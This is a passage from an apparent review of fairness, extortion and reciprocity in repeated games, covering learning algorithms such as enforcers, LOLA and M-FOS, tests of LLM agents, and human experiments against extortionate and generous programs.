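In a symmetric game that may end, the cost cannot always reach zero, because exactly fair strategies require an endless game. With the same values of ψ and δ = 0.99, a TFT player who opens with cooperation has a cost of 0.05 after each round in which the opponent defects and zero after every other round. The 0.05 matches the largest payoff gap a TFT player can face at this δ.

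### Tests of the enforcer

In the first test, an enforcer played the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1 against 100 opponents, one after another, for about 10,000 rounds in total (δ = 0.99). Each opponent had a random memory-one strategy and did not learn. McAvoy and colleagues then worked out every pair of payoffs the two players could get, whatever strategy the opponent used. Before the enforcer learned, these pairs covered a wide area, and an opponent could easily exploit it. Afterwards, they had shrunk almost to a line between (1, 1) and (3, 3), as they would for TFT.

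The coin game gave a similar result.

The third game was a donation game with three actions. A player can defect, give up 1 point so that the other gains 3, or give up 2.5 points so that the other gains 4. If both players make the larger gift every round, they get 1.5 points each, compared with 2 for the smaller gift. The enforcer again learned to keep payoffs nearly equal. A selfish opponent then does best by making the smaller gift, which the enforcer matches. The pair therefore reaches its best joint outcome, even though the enforcer's objective doesn't include efficiency.

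McAvoy and colleagues also had the enforcer in this game aim to fall twice as far short of 2 points as the opponent does, which no strategy can guarantee. The enforcer's strategy allowed an area of possible payoffs instead of a line, but the opponent's best reply was still the smaller gift. An enforcer can therefore lead an opponent to a good outcome without an exact relation between their payoffs. An exact relation does help if learning might stop early, because the fair strategy keeps payoffs close together along the way. The paper makes a similar comparison between WSLS and TFT in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, −2, 5 and 0. A selfish learner eventually cooperates with both, but with WSLS this can take a long time and the WSLS player may lose payoff in the meantime, whereas with TFT both players' payoffs rise steadily.

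In the last test, rounds of the prisoner's dilemma alternated with stretches of empty rounds, in which the players' moves did not affect their payoffs. A player who remembers only the previous round can still respond to a defection from several rounds ago by using moves in the empty rounds as memory. The player copies the opponent's previous move in the first empty round, then repeats that move until the payoffs return.

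The opponent this time was a selfish learner using policy gradient, a standard method that makes successful actions more likely. Averaged over 100 runs, both players' payoffs rose slowly. Some pairs quickly reached full cooperation, while others made little progress. In the slow run that McAvoy and colleagues examined, the enforcer had already brought the possible payoffs close to a line after 100 games, so the opponent would have gained by cooperating but did not discover this.

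These tests show that the method works, but they are not very demanding, because copying already equalises payoffs in the first three games and the copy-and-repeat rule does so in the fourth. A harder test would be a periodic game in which a fair strategy exists but TFT is not fair, such as the one in Nakamura and Ueda's study that required probabilities of 5/7 and 2/5.

### What an enforcer cannot do

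Once an enforcer has found a fair strategy, it has to keep that strategy fixed. McAvoy and colleagues describe it as effectively removing itself from the game and relying on a selfish opponent to raise both payoffs. If the opponent is a poor learner, both players may stay close to mutual defection. Two enforcers could also stay there, because mutual defection already satisfies their objective of equal payoffs. A fairness-seeking learner would try to raise the total payoff, but this gives a selfish opponent a temporary advantage, which an enforcer with a fixed fair strategy never does.

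The enforcer also needs to see the opponent's payoff in each round to calculate the cost, so hidden costs of the kind that Liu and colleagues studied would mislead it.

McAvoy and colleagues limited their examples to two players and a few states, partly so that they could draw the set of possible payoffs. They also assumed that the players are interchangeable, but self-driving cars from different manufacturers, for example, might not be. In larger games, payoffs may come long after the actions that caused them, and it is not known when a player could force payoffs onto a line.

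### Shaping what the opponent learns

An enforcer does not need to know how its opponent learns. Opponent-shaping algorithms try to influence the learning itself. The best-known early example is LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018. An ordinary learner adjusts its own parameters θ_X to raise its payoff V_X(θ_X, θ_Y) and treats the opponent's parameters θ_Y as fixed. According to *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024), a LOLA learner assumes that the opponent is about to take a selfish learning step Δθ_Y, and maximises

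V_X(θ_X, θ_Y + Δθ_Y).

It can therefore gain by rewarding cooperation now, because the opponent's next step will then make the opponent more cooperative.

LOLA has no fairness objective, but two LOLA learners often learn to play TFT. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a retrospective on unexpected results in AI research, reports that this surprised the researchers. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) introduced a version with better convergence guarantees, and its learners also mostly ended up playing TFT. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) lists LOLA's drawbacks: it must know the opponent's learning rule, its calculations are noisy, and it looks only one learning step ahead.

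Algorithms that look further ahead have found less equal ways to play. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) presents M-FOS, which learns from experience how its play affects an opponent over many learning steps. Against a simple selfish learner, M-FOS first plays TFT until the opponent cooperates often enough, then alternates between something close to extortion and outright defection. It also beat LOLA, scoring −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09 in a game where mutual defection gives each player −2. LOLA therefore did worse than it would have by always defecting. A fixed extortionate strategy could not have done this, since no strategy can hold an unconditional defector below the mutual-defection payoff. M-FOS could because LOLA kept adjusting to M-FOS's earlier play.

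Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted the idea to language models. They trained two copies of a small model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, to play 20-round prisoner's dilemmas. When both copies learned selfishly, they ended up defecting and each got 1 point a round. When one copy trained as a shaper, updating only after it had seen the other learn for five games, it got 3.96 points a round and the other got 0.10. The shaper was fairly cooperative at first, then gradually cooperated less while the other kept cooperating.

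Shaping can also produce equal outcomes if the shaper's rewards favour them. In another experiment, Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's rewards so that it earned the most from mutual cooperation. The pair then cooperated almost all the time, and the other player's payoff rose from 1 to 2.86 points a round.

A TFT player would be safe from this kind of exploitation, because a shaper profits from changes in its opponent's strategy and a TFT player's strategy never changes. It isn't clear how fairness-seeking learners, which do change their strategies, would do against a shaper, because McAvoy and colleagues tested them only against selfish learners and each other.

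### Reciprocity in language models

Language models can also play repeated games without special training. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) measures two influences on their moves. Reciprocity is how much more often a model cooperates after its partner cooperated than after its partner defected. Persistence is how much more often it cooperates after cooperating itself than after defecting itself. Persistence was generally stronger. Reciprocity was positive in four models and negative in one, Qwen.

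This does not by itself show that the models play unfairly. TFT has a reciprocity of 1 and a persistence of 0, but any fair strategy (1, 1 − k, k, 0) has a reciprocity of k and a persistence of 1 − k. A player with k = 0.2 responds much more to its own last move than to the opponent's and still equalises payoffs in the long run. A strategy is unfair if its reciprocity is zero or less, or if its reciprocity and persistence do not add up to 1.

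Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on games that included a 10-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1. In one example, the other player defected twice in a row after four rounds of mutual cooperation. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in the next round, where a TFT player would have defected. GPT-5 Nano defected, as it did in nearly every round of every game.

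The models also differed in how they played the last round. In the 10-round cooperation games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9 and never in round 10, while Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in round 10. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator in the last round gains 5 points on the other player, who has no chance to win them back. That adds half a point per round to the gap between their average payoffs over 10 rounds.

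## How people play against fair, generous and extortionate programs

Experimenters often have people play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against a computer program, because knowing the program's strategy lets them calculate how much each person could have earned. When two people play each other, an observer can see that one of them refuses to cooperate but not how many points the refusal loses, since that depends on the other player's strategy. Defecting is the best reply to an unconditional defector, but it gives up 2 points a round against a TFT player.

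With the usual payoffs, the best reply to a fair, generous or extortionate program is to cooperate in every round, so people who care only about money should eventually cooperate with all three. Those who also care about equal payoffs have a reason to cooperate less with an extortionate program.

### Sixty students and four programs

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) matched each of 60 first-year biology students in Germany with one of four programs. The two strong programs used the extortionate and generous strategies with χ = 3 from the earlier examples, and the two mild programs used the same kinds of strategy with χ = 1.5. Each student played 60 rounds against the same program without knowing in advance how many there would be. The payoffs R, S, T and P were 30, 0, 50 and 10 cents, so 10 cents corresponds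 to one point in the table.

| Program | People | Cooperation by people | Person's payoff | Program's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 16 | 29.6% | 1.28 | 1.92 |
| Mild extortion | 14 | 39.5% | 1.65 | 2.08 |
| Mild generosity | 14 | 64.8% | 2.60 | 2.35 |
| Strong generosity | 16 | 70.3% | 2.80 | 2.37 |

No extortionate program finished behind its human opponent. But people cooperated with the generous programs 67.7% of the time and with the extortionate ones only 34.2%, so the generous programs earned over 18% more on average.

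The difference in cooperation grew during the game. Cooperation with the generous programs rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten. With the extortionate programs it went from 30% to 40%, an increase that could be due to chance. A third of the people playing against extortionate programs never cooperated in the last ten rounds, compared with one person in 30 playing against generous ones.

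Of the 30 people who played a generous program, 14 earned exactly the same payoff as it did, and 13 of those 14 cooperated in at least 55 rounds. A generous program can therefore lead to equal payoffs, as a fair one does, provided the other player cooperates. Only one person earned the same payoff as an extortionate program, and in that match each side cooperated once.

Five of the 16 people who faced the strong generous program took advantage of it. They cooperated in 17 rounds or fewer and averaged 2.53 points to the program's 1.31. A fair program would have kept the payoffs nearly equal. These five also lost money by defecting, since the other 11 averaged 2.92 points.

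### The price of refusing to cooperate

A person who cooperated in every round with the strong extortioner could expect to earn about €11.40, and one who always defected would earn €6. The average person earned €7.65, nearly €4 less than they could have expected from always cooperating.

Hilbe and colleagues describe withholding cooperation as a form of costly punishment, in which someone pays to reduce another player's payoff. They found that, among people who faced the strong extortioner, those who cooperated 10 percentage points less often earned 1.1 cents less per round on average, while the program earned 2.9 cents less, about 2.6 times the person's loss. This ratio is close to those that researchers use in experiments where people can pay to fine each other.

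The ratio reflects the program's design more than people's behaviour. A ZD program enforces a linear relation between the two payoffs, so in the long run it loses χ points for every point the person gives up. For the four programs in the table, the observed ratios were 2.6, 1.5, 1.8 and 3.7, and the values of χ are 3, 1.5, 1.5 and 3. Withholding cooperation would therefore reduce a generous program's payoff about as much as an extortionate one's. Against a fair program, each side would lose the same amount.

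Withholding cooperation narrows an extortionate program's lead over a person but widens a person's lead over a generous one. Someone who valued each point gained on the opponent equally, whether behind or ahead, would have the same reason to defect against both. People refused to cooperate far more often against extortion, so they seem to have minded being behind more than they enjoyed being ahead. More than half of the participants said afterwards that equality had affected their decisions.

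It is less clear that people meant to punish their opponent. Punishment in the usual sense requires knowing that refusing to cooperate lowers your own payoff, and nobody had told the participants that cooperating would raise theirs. Some may have defected simply because they thought it was the best reply to an opponent who defected so often.

### Longer games against a known computer

In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) tested two possible reasons for extortion's poor result. The instructions in the 2014 experiment had mentioned only a "co-player", without saying whether this was a person or a program. Six students took part in each session, so many probably assumed they were playing against someone else in the room. Sixty rounds may also have been too few to learn how a program that makes random choices responds.

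Wang and colleagues recruited 256 students in China and used the same two strong programs and the same payoffs. They varied the length of the game and whether people knew they were playing against a computer, with 32 people in each of the eight combinations.

| Rounds | Knew it was a computer | Program with the higher payoff | Cooperation with the extortioner over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | No | Generous | No clear trend |
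| 60 | Yes | No significant difference | No clear trend |
| 500 | No | Generous | Fell |
| 500 | Yes | Extortionate | Rose |

In the 500-round games where people knew they were playing a computer, the extortionate programs averaged 2.94 points a round and their human opponents 1.70. The generous programs averaged 2.26 and their opponents 2.75. People cooperated about equally often with both, 68.4% of the time with extortionate programs and 64.5% with generous ones. Between the first 100 rounds and the last 100, their cooperation rose from 56% to 76% with extortionate programs and from 51% to 72% with generous ones. Half of the extortionate programs averaged more than 3 points a round, the payoff for mutual cooperation.

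The reversal happened almost entirely because extortion did better. The strong extortionate program's payoff rose from 1.92 in Germany to 2.94 in these longer games, while the strong generous program's fell slightly, from 2.37 to 2.26.

Differences between the two groups of students cannot easily explain this, because generosity was also the more profitable strategy against the Chinese students who played 60 rounds without knowing that their opponent was a computer. Playing more rounds was not enough by itself, since people who did not know they were playing a computer cooperated less and less with the extortioner over 500 rounds. Knowing was not enough in 60 rounds either, because people who knew still cooperated significantly more with the generous program than with the extortionate one.

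The two conditions plausibly work together. Knowing that the opponent is a computer removes some of the reasons to refuse to cooperate, and a long game gives people time to discover that cooperating earns them more. Expecting a long game may also matter. People in the long games knew from the start that they would play many rounds, and Wang and colleagues found that behaviour in the first 60 rounds already differed between the long and short games.

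The experimenters also told the informed groups two things at once by saying that they would face "a fixed computer program". These groups knew that no other person was taking more than their share, which could make the inequality easier to accept. They also knew that refusing to cooperate could not make the program change its strategy. The uninformed groups heard only that they would play "a fixed opponent", which could just mean the same opponent in every round. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of playing a machine from the effect of knowing that the strategy will never change. Wang and colleagues leave open whether people would respond in the same way to a person with a fixed strategy.

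*Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2015 preprint) gives more detail on the 500-round games in which people knew about the computer. The table compares its results with those of the 2014 experiment, showing how often people cooperated after a given move by the program.

| Program and experiment | After the program cooperated | After the program defected |
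|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion, 2014 | 81.5% | 19.1% |
| Strong extortion, known computer, 500 rounds | 78.5% | 60.8% |
| Strong generosity, 2014 | 80.6% | 35.1% |
| Strong generosity, known computer, 500 rounds | 66.5% | 41.2% |

People in the two experiments returned the extortioner's cooperation about equally often. When it defected, people in the longer games usually cooperated anyway, much more often than in the other experiment, and an extortioner depends on this response. People in the longer games also returned the generous program's cooperation less often than the German students had, so some were probably taking advantage of it.

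### Whether payoff-seeking explains how people adapted

In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2022), McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed the 2014 data to see whether people adapted like the selfish learners or the fairness-seeking learners in their simulations.

The two strong programs offer a good test of whether people are selfish or seek fairness, because they give similar financial incentives. With either program, when a person's cooperation earns the program an extra point, the person gains a third of a point. Selfish learners should therefore come to cooperate with both programs. Learners who seek fairness should cooperate fully only with the generous one, because payoffs against an extortioner are equal only if both sides defect.

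McAvoy and colleagues simulated both kinds of learner, starting each with a 35% chance of cooperating in any situation and giving it 100 opportunities to revise its strategy. The simulated learners behaved as expected. The human participants cooperated 31.3% of the time against each strong program in the first three rounds. In the last three rounds, they cooperated 85.4% of the time against the generous program but only 33.3% against the extortioner. For the mild programs, the difference in cooperation over the whole game was smaller and not statistically significant.

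This is good evidence that people don't reliably move towards whatever raises their long-run payoff. If anything, the financial incentive to cooperate was stronger against the extortioner than against the generous program. In the 2014 data, cooperating 10 percentage points more often was associated with earning 1.1 cents more a round against the strong extortioner and 0.6 cents more against the strong generous program.

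This is weaker evidence that people were pursuing equal payoffs, because simple reciprocity would produce much the same pattern. Across all four programs, people cooperated 81.1% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22.0% after it had defected. The next table shows the long-run results if everyone followed these two probabilities regardless of which program they faced, followed by what Hilbe and colleagues observed.

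| Program | Cooperation by people: calculated, observed | Program's payoff: calculated, observed |
|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 33%, 30% | 2.07, 1.92 |
| Mild extortion | 42%, 40% | 2.20, 2.08 |
| Mild generosity | 60%, 65% | 2.38, 2.35 |
| Strong generosity | 65%, 70% | 2.41, 2.37 |

The single rule accounts for nearly four-fifths of the difference in cooperation between the two strong programs. Extortionate programs defect more, people defect in return, and both sides then cooperate less. The calculation is rough because it makes people look more reciprocal than they are. People who cooperate a lot for other reasons also get more cooperation from the program. Still, the result suggests that people could resist extortion without recognising it. Hilbe and colleagues point out that extortion is hard to notice because no single move reveals it.

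Reciprocity may be a way of pursuing fairness, so the two explanations overlap. But concern about another person's higher earnings can't be the whole explanation. In the 60-round games run by Wang and colleagues, people who knew they faced a computer still cooperated less with the extortioner, although no other person was benefiting at their expense. Slow learning, or a habit of answering defection with defection, would explain this better. McAvoy and colleagues write that the difference in cooperation disappears once people know they face a computer, but in this experiment that was true only of the 500-round games.

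In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) removed most of the need to learn by telling people that they were playing against a computer that used the trigger strategy, which never forgives a defection. Only 1–3% of people always chose as a rational player would, and only 3–8% did so at least 95% of the time. Departures from the payoff-maximising reply are therefore common even when people know the program's exact strategy, and they are not in themselves evidence of a concern for fairness.

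### Programs that copy

The extortionate and generous programs lie on either side of the fair line, and neither experiment included a program on it. The most similar program to TFT in these studies is the imitation program from the market experiment that inspired *Unbeatable Imitation*. In that experiment, reported in *Rage Against the Machines* (Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues, 2008), each participant chose the output of one of two firms in Cournot competition and played 40 rounds against one of five programs. Participants knew that their opponent was a computer, but not which rule it followed. Of the 681 first-time participants, 631 played online for a place on a high-score list and 50 played for money in a laboratory.

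People often tried to exploit the programs, and some became very good at it. One program always chose the most profitable reply to the person's previous output. Nearly a third of the returning players produced a large amount every round, which forced this program to cut back. One player did better by repeating a cycle of 108, 70, 54 and 42 units, which gave an expected profit of 1,520 a round, almost the highest any cycle could achieve.

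The imitation program, which copied the person's last output only after earning less than the person, was the only program that earned more than its human opponents on average. In the main online version, people produced 46 units on average and the program produced 48. Their joint profit would have been highest if each had produced 27. Profit per unit was about 13, instead of the 54 it would have been at that lower output. Both sides' profits fell as the game went on.

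A few people learned to keep their output low against the imitation program. In each of the first five rounds, 1% of first-time players kept it at or below 30, compared with 16% of returning players. Against the other programs, the share never exceeded 3%.

These results don't show how people would respond to TFT, because the imitation program rarely rewards restraint. If a person cuts output while the price is still above cost, the program usually earns more than the person, so it doesn't copy the cut. A TFT program would copy it in the next round, and the person would soon benefit. TFT would also keep the two firms' long-run profits equal, whereas the imitation program can keep earning more than the person indefinitely.

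Experiments in which people knowingly play the prisoner's dilemma against a computer go back to the 1970s, long before Press and Dyson described the ZD family. There is therefore little direct evidence on how a fair program compares with extortionate and generous ones, but the reciprocal rule from the 2014 data gives an estimate. Against TFT, people who followed this rule would cooperate about 54% of the time, and both sides would average 2.32 points. TFT would earn more than either extortioner and slightly less than the generous programs.

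The response rates from the 500-round games with a known computer suggest that TFT would earn between 2.4 and 2.7, depending on whether people treat it more like the generous program or the extortionate one. This is more than the generous program's 2.26 and less than the extortioner's 2.94. These estimates assume that people would respond to a fair program as they did to the others. People might cooperate more with TFT, because it rewards cooperation more than either strong program does, responds predictably, and never finishes ahead of its opponent.

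## Which strategies people choose against each other

When two people play each other, an experimenter can observe their moves but not their full strategies, because a strategy also covers situations that never arose. Someone who always cooperates with a steady cooperator could be using TFT, the trigger strategy or unconditional cooperation, and of these only TFT is fair.

### Inferring a rule from moves

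Researchers usually start from a list of candidate strategies and assume that each person follows one of them but makes the wrong move with a small probability, 1 − β, in each round. Suppose someone plays C, D, D while the opponent plays D, C, C. With β = 0.95, the candidates compare as follows.

| Candidate | Moves it predicts | Probability of the first two moves | Probability of all three |
|---|---|---|---|
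| TFT | C, D, C | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Trigger strategy | C, D, D | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Always defect | D, D, D | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The researchers then look for the β and the population shares φ₁, φ₂ and so on that make everyone's choices as likely as possible. If P_i(k) is the probability of all of person i's moves under strategy k, they maximise the product, over all people, of

φ₁P_i(1) + φ₂P_i(2) + …

In the example, two rounds of play give no evidence of whether the person uses TFT or the trigger strategy. The two rules differ only after the player has defected and the opponent has cooperated, so the player's moves can't differ before round 3. With δ = 0.5, only a quarter of matches reach round 3, and the moves differ there only if the opponent defected in round 1 and cooperated in round 2. WSLS also makes the same moves as TFT in the first two rounds. Unconditional cooperation can differ from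 TFT in round 2, but only if the opponent defects in round 1.

The result also depends on which strategies are on the list. Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber estimated in 2012 that 55% of the people in one experimental treatment used TFT. Using the same data, Yves Breitmoser estimated in 2015 that 90% used "semi-grim", a randomising rule that cooperates with the same intermediate probability whenever the two players' last moves differed. The fair strategy with k = 0.5, (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0), is semi-grim, but most semi-grim strategies are not fair.

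### Asking people to write the rule down

The alternative is to ask people what their rule is, as Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019) did in *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. In their game, T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12, and R was either 32 or 48. People first played a series of partners for about 20 minutes. They then wrote a plan by answering five questions: what to choose in round 1 and after each of the four possible outcomes. For another 20 minutes they kept making their own moves, and after each match they saw what the plan would have done and could revise it. In the final 15 or so matches the plan determined every choice, so a careless plan could cost them money.

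Writing a plan seems to have had little effect on behaviour. In a comparison that included earlier sessions without plans, it changed the overall cooperation rate by at most about 4 percentage points.

Because people made choices and wrote plans in the same matches, Dal Bó and Fréchette could also check the statistical method against the plans. It recovered them fairly well overall but was less accurate for TFT. With δ = 0.75 and R = 48, TFT made up 36% of plans but only 13% of the estimate from people's choices. The method overestimated the trigger strategy, at 56% instead of 41%. With δ = 0.9 and R = 32, where a match lasts ten rounds on average, TFT's share was 50% in both the plans and the estimate.

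These figures cover only people whose plans were among five common rules. In the full data for δ = 0.9, 39% of plans were TFT but the estimate was 52%, probably because the method has to assign people with unlisted rules to a listed one. Longer matches help separate the listed rules but cannot make up for an incomplete list. Varied opponents also help. In simulations against opponents who cooperated at random, the estimates came close to the true shares even with data from a single person.

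### How common TFT is

The table shows the last plan that each person wrote. Each row covers 44 to 56 people, and less common rules make up the remainder.

| δ | R | TFT | TFT, but opening with defection | Trigger strategy | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 6% | 12% | 6% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 48 | 13% | 5% | 36% | 32% |
| 0.75 | 32 | 11% | 18% | 5% | 41% |
| 0.75 | 48 | 33% | 0% | 39% | 9% |
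| 0.9 | 32 | 42% | 10% | 12% | 14% |

Tit-for-tat (TFT) became more common as the game got longer and as mutual cooperation paid more. TFT that opens with defection is also fair in an endless game, so between 18% and 52% of people chose a rule that would equalise long-run payoffs.

Part of this pattern fits the incentives. When R = 32, someone facing a TFT player earns 50 + 12δ over two rounds by alternating between defection and cooperation, and 32 + 32δ by cooperating steadily. Alternating earns more when δ is below 0.9, so TFT fails to deter this exploitation in the shorter games. But when R = 48, TFT deters defection even at δ = 0.5, yet only 13% of people chose TFT. Many more chose the trigger strategy, perhaps because the two rules rarely lead to different moves in such short matches.

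How people are asked also affects which strategy they choose. In other sessions, people could pick a rule from a menu of plain descriptions or build their own. With δ = 0.9 and R = 32, 24% of the 34 people in these sessions chose TFT, compared with 42% of the 50 people who answered the five questions. TFT's share was 21% with an interface that offered still more options, including rules based on past payoffs or on the previous two rounds. With δ = 0.5 and R = 48, however, TFT's share was higher with the menu (29%) than with the five questions (13%).

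Dal Bó and Fréchette also used the menu with δ = 0.95, which gives games of 20 rounds on average. TFT's share was 25%, nearly the same as at δ = 0.9. The trigger strategy's share fell from 21% to 6%, while that of a more patient version, which starts to punish only after two consecutive rounds with a defection, rose from 6% to 14%. They suggest that people are reluctant to begin a long punishment when many rounds may remain. Of the rules, 92% depended on at most the previous two rounds.

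Later experimenters let people write down probabilities instead of fixed moves. Most people randomised, but tit-for-tat, the trigger strategy and constant defection still accounted for most behaviour. So tit-for-tat is one of the most common rules, although in most conditions a majority choose something else.

### Taking more when partners will tolerate it

A person who uses TFT may have no better option. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) tested whether people would take more than an equal share if they could, using a game that gives one player a better chance to do so. A truster and a trustee choose at the same time whether to cooperate, and each earns 4 if both do. If a truster whose partner defects gets 0, the thresholds in the paper imply these payoffs, with the truster's first:

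| | Trustee cooperates | Trustee defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Truster cooperates** | 4, 4 | 0, 6 |
| **Truster defects** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

A trustee who cooperates with probability q gives a truster who always trusts 4q points on average and gets 6 − 2q. Trusting is worthwhile as long as q is above 1/4. At q = 0.75, the truster gets 3 and the trustee 4.5. D'Arcangelo and colleagues call this extortion because the trustee gets more than the mutual-cooperation payoff and still leaves the truster a reason to cooperate. Unlike an extortionate ZD strategy, this one doesn't depend on what the other player does.

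Whether this can be part of a Nash equilibrium depends on what trusters see. Suppose they see only the trustee's last move. If the trustee cooperates three-quarters of the time, a truster should cooperate even after seeing a defection, because the chance of cooperation next time is still three-quarters. But then defecting doesn't make trusters less likely to cooperate, so the trustee should defect every time. If trusters can see q itself, they can set a minimum and stop cooperating with anyone whose q falls below it. An equilibrium then exists for any minimum from 1/4 to 1, provided the trustee cares enough about future rounds.

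The experiment tested this with 112 students at the University of Trento in Italy. Each played at least 20 rounds, keeping the same role but meeting a new partner every round. Trusters saw their partner's last move in one condition and how often the partner had cooperated so far in the other. In a second part, students submitted simple programs to play for them. A trustee's program cooperated with a fixed probability of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

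| | Trusters saw the last move | Trusters saw the frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Trustees who averaged more than 4, own moves | 0 of 27 | 10 of 29 |
| Trustees who averaged more than 4, programs | 0 of 27 | 17 of 29 |
| Median trustee payoff, own moves | 3.65 | 3.84 |
| Median trustee payoff, programs | 3.80 | 4.14 |

Trustees thus earned more than 4 only where extortion could be part of an equilibrium. When trusters saw the frequency, 52% of trustees submitted the program with q = 0.75 and 24% submitted the one that always cooperated. When trusters saw only the last move, 48% of trustees chose always to cooperate, and TFT was by far the most common rule among trusters.

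Many trustees also tried to take more when trusters saw only the last move, although this could not succeed. In that condition, D'Arcangelo and colleagues classified 63% of trustees as extortionate from their own moves and 48% from their programs. The first figure probably overstates how many were trying to extort, because it includes the 15% of trustees who defected just once in 20 rounds.

Among the trusters who saw the frequency and whose rule the researchers could classify, nobody insisted on full cooperation. The most common minimum was 50%, at which the truster gets 2 points and the trustee 5. D'Arcangelo and colleagues contrast this with the ultimatum game, in which some people reject any offer below half. If a trustee cooperates only a quarter of the time, the truster earns 1 point whether they trust or refuse. A truster who sets the minimum at 50% may therefore care only about their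 own payoff.

### Unequal power in the prisoner's dilemma

The trust game gives its two roles different payoffs. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016) instead used a prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, at 10 cents a point, and gave one player power over the others. This "double player" played 60 rounds against each of two "single players", who did not play each other. In 17 groups, the partners stayed the same throughout. In the other 29, a third single player earned nothing while waiting, and after every ten rounds the double player could replace one of the active partners with that person. The participants were 167 first-year biology students in Germany.

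The researchers classed a double player as an extortioner if the player cooperated clearly less than their partners and the more cooperative partner still earned more than the less cooperative one. Of the 29 double players who could replace people, 13 were extortioners, compared with one of the 17 who could not. The table gives average payoffs per interaction, in points.

| Groups | Double player | Single players | Gap |
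|---|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 2.07 | 1.88 | 0.19 |
| Replacement, all groups | 2.43 | 1.94 | 0.49 |
| Replacement, extortioner | 2.71 | 1.61 | 1.10 |
| Replacement, no extortioner | 2.21 | 2.21 | 0 |

Extortioners cooperated in 37.1% of rounds and their partners in 59.2%. The perfect equality in the last row results partly from the sorting, because a large gap in cooperation was one of the criteria for classifying someone as an extortioner.

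Double players used their power to punish low cooperation, replacing 51% of partners who had cooperated in half the rounds or fewer but only 17% of those who had cooperated more. A single player using TFT would have kept their payoff level with an extortioner's while active, but copying a partner who cooperated 37% of the time would have made them a likely candidate for replacement. Replaced players earned nothing for at least ten rounds.

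The single players mostly gave in. They cooperated 78% of the time after an extortioner cooperated and 44% of the time after an extortioner defected. The corresponding rates for extortioners were 43% and 21%. More than half of an extortioner's income came from rounds in which the extortioner defected and the single player cooperated.

### Choosing someone else to play

People may also prefer an unequal outcome when someone else bargains for them. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016) tested this with 630 German students in a game modelled on climate negotiations. Each of six players starts with €40 and can pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the group collects €120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, they lose it with 90% probability. An equal share of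 the target is €20 per person. In the paper, "selfish" players are those who give less than this, and "fair" players are all the others.

The experiment had 15 groups of six, 15 groups of 18 with a target of €360, and 15 groups of 18 divided into six "countries" of three. In each country, one representative decided for all three members. Each group played three games. The computer picked the first representatives at random, and before the second and third games each country voted on whether to keep its representative.

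In the first game, before anyone had voted, 33% of the groups with representatives reached the target, compared with 60% of the groups of six. Representatives who kept their position in the first vote had contributed less than those who lost it, but in the second vote the two did not differ in this way. In most groups, players also wrote pledges. Those who pledged to be selfish voted for selfish candidates 71% of the time, and those who pledged to be fair voted for fair candidates 79% of the time. Selfish representatives who won re-election stayed selfish in 34 of 42 cases.

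The other players made up the shortfall in 73 of the 135 games across all three designs. In one group of six, for instance, three selfish players gave a total of €44 and the other three gave €76. The selfish players kept €25.33 each on average, and the others kept €14.67. If nobody had contributed, each player could have expected to keep only €4.

Milinski and colleagues call the selfish players extortioners because they earned more than the others, made it worthwhile for the others to compensate, and behaved consistently. This evidence is weaker than it would be in the prisoner's dilemma, where an extortioner has to reward cooperation to make it worthwhile. Here the threat of losing everything makes it worthwhile to compensate. If one player in a group of six gave nothing, the other five would still do better to pay €24 each and keep €16. But the selfish players raised their contributions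 during the game, so at least some of them seem to have responded to what the others did.

### Three reasons for equal payoffs

Nearly equal payoffs alone cannot show why two people played as they did. They may want equality, they may be reciprocating each other's moves out of habit, or each may be pursuing their own payoff against a partner who would retaliate.

The written plans are evidence that people don't reciprocate only out of habit. A plan states what someone would do after every possible outcome, so a habitual reciprocator should write down TFT in short games as well as long ones. But TFT's share rose from 6% to 42% as δ rose from 0.5 to 0.9 with R = 32, as one would expect if many people reciprocate because it earns them more.

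The trustees' choices in Trento are evidence against a general wish for equality. When trustees could defect some of the time without losing their partners' trust, about three-quarters submitted a program that did so. When a single defection was likely to bring retaliation, full cooperation was the most common choice. Fear of retaliation explains this difference better than a dislike of unequal payoffs does.

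The climate game separates self-interest from reciprocity and from the desire not to end up behind. Either of those two motives would lead a player to give less when others contribute little. But by the third game, fair representatives gave more when their group contained more selfish ones. They accepted a smaller payoff than the others because they would probably have lost nearly everything by refusing. Single players who kept cooperating with an extortioner were in a similar position.

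Self-interest does not explain every choice either. Duffy and colleagues note that some people cooperate even in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, where their partner cannot retaliate. In the 2014 experiment with programs, Hilbe and colleagues found that people gave up money by refusing to cooperate fully with an extortioner. This behaviour fits either reciprocity or a wish for equality.

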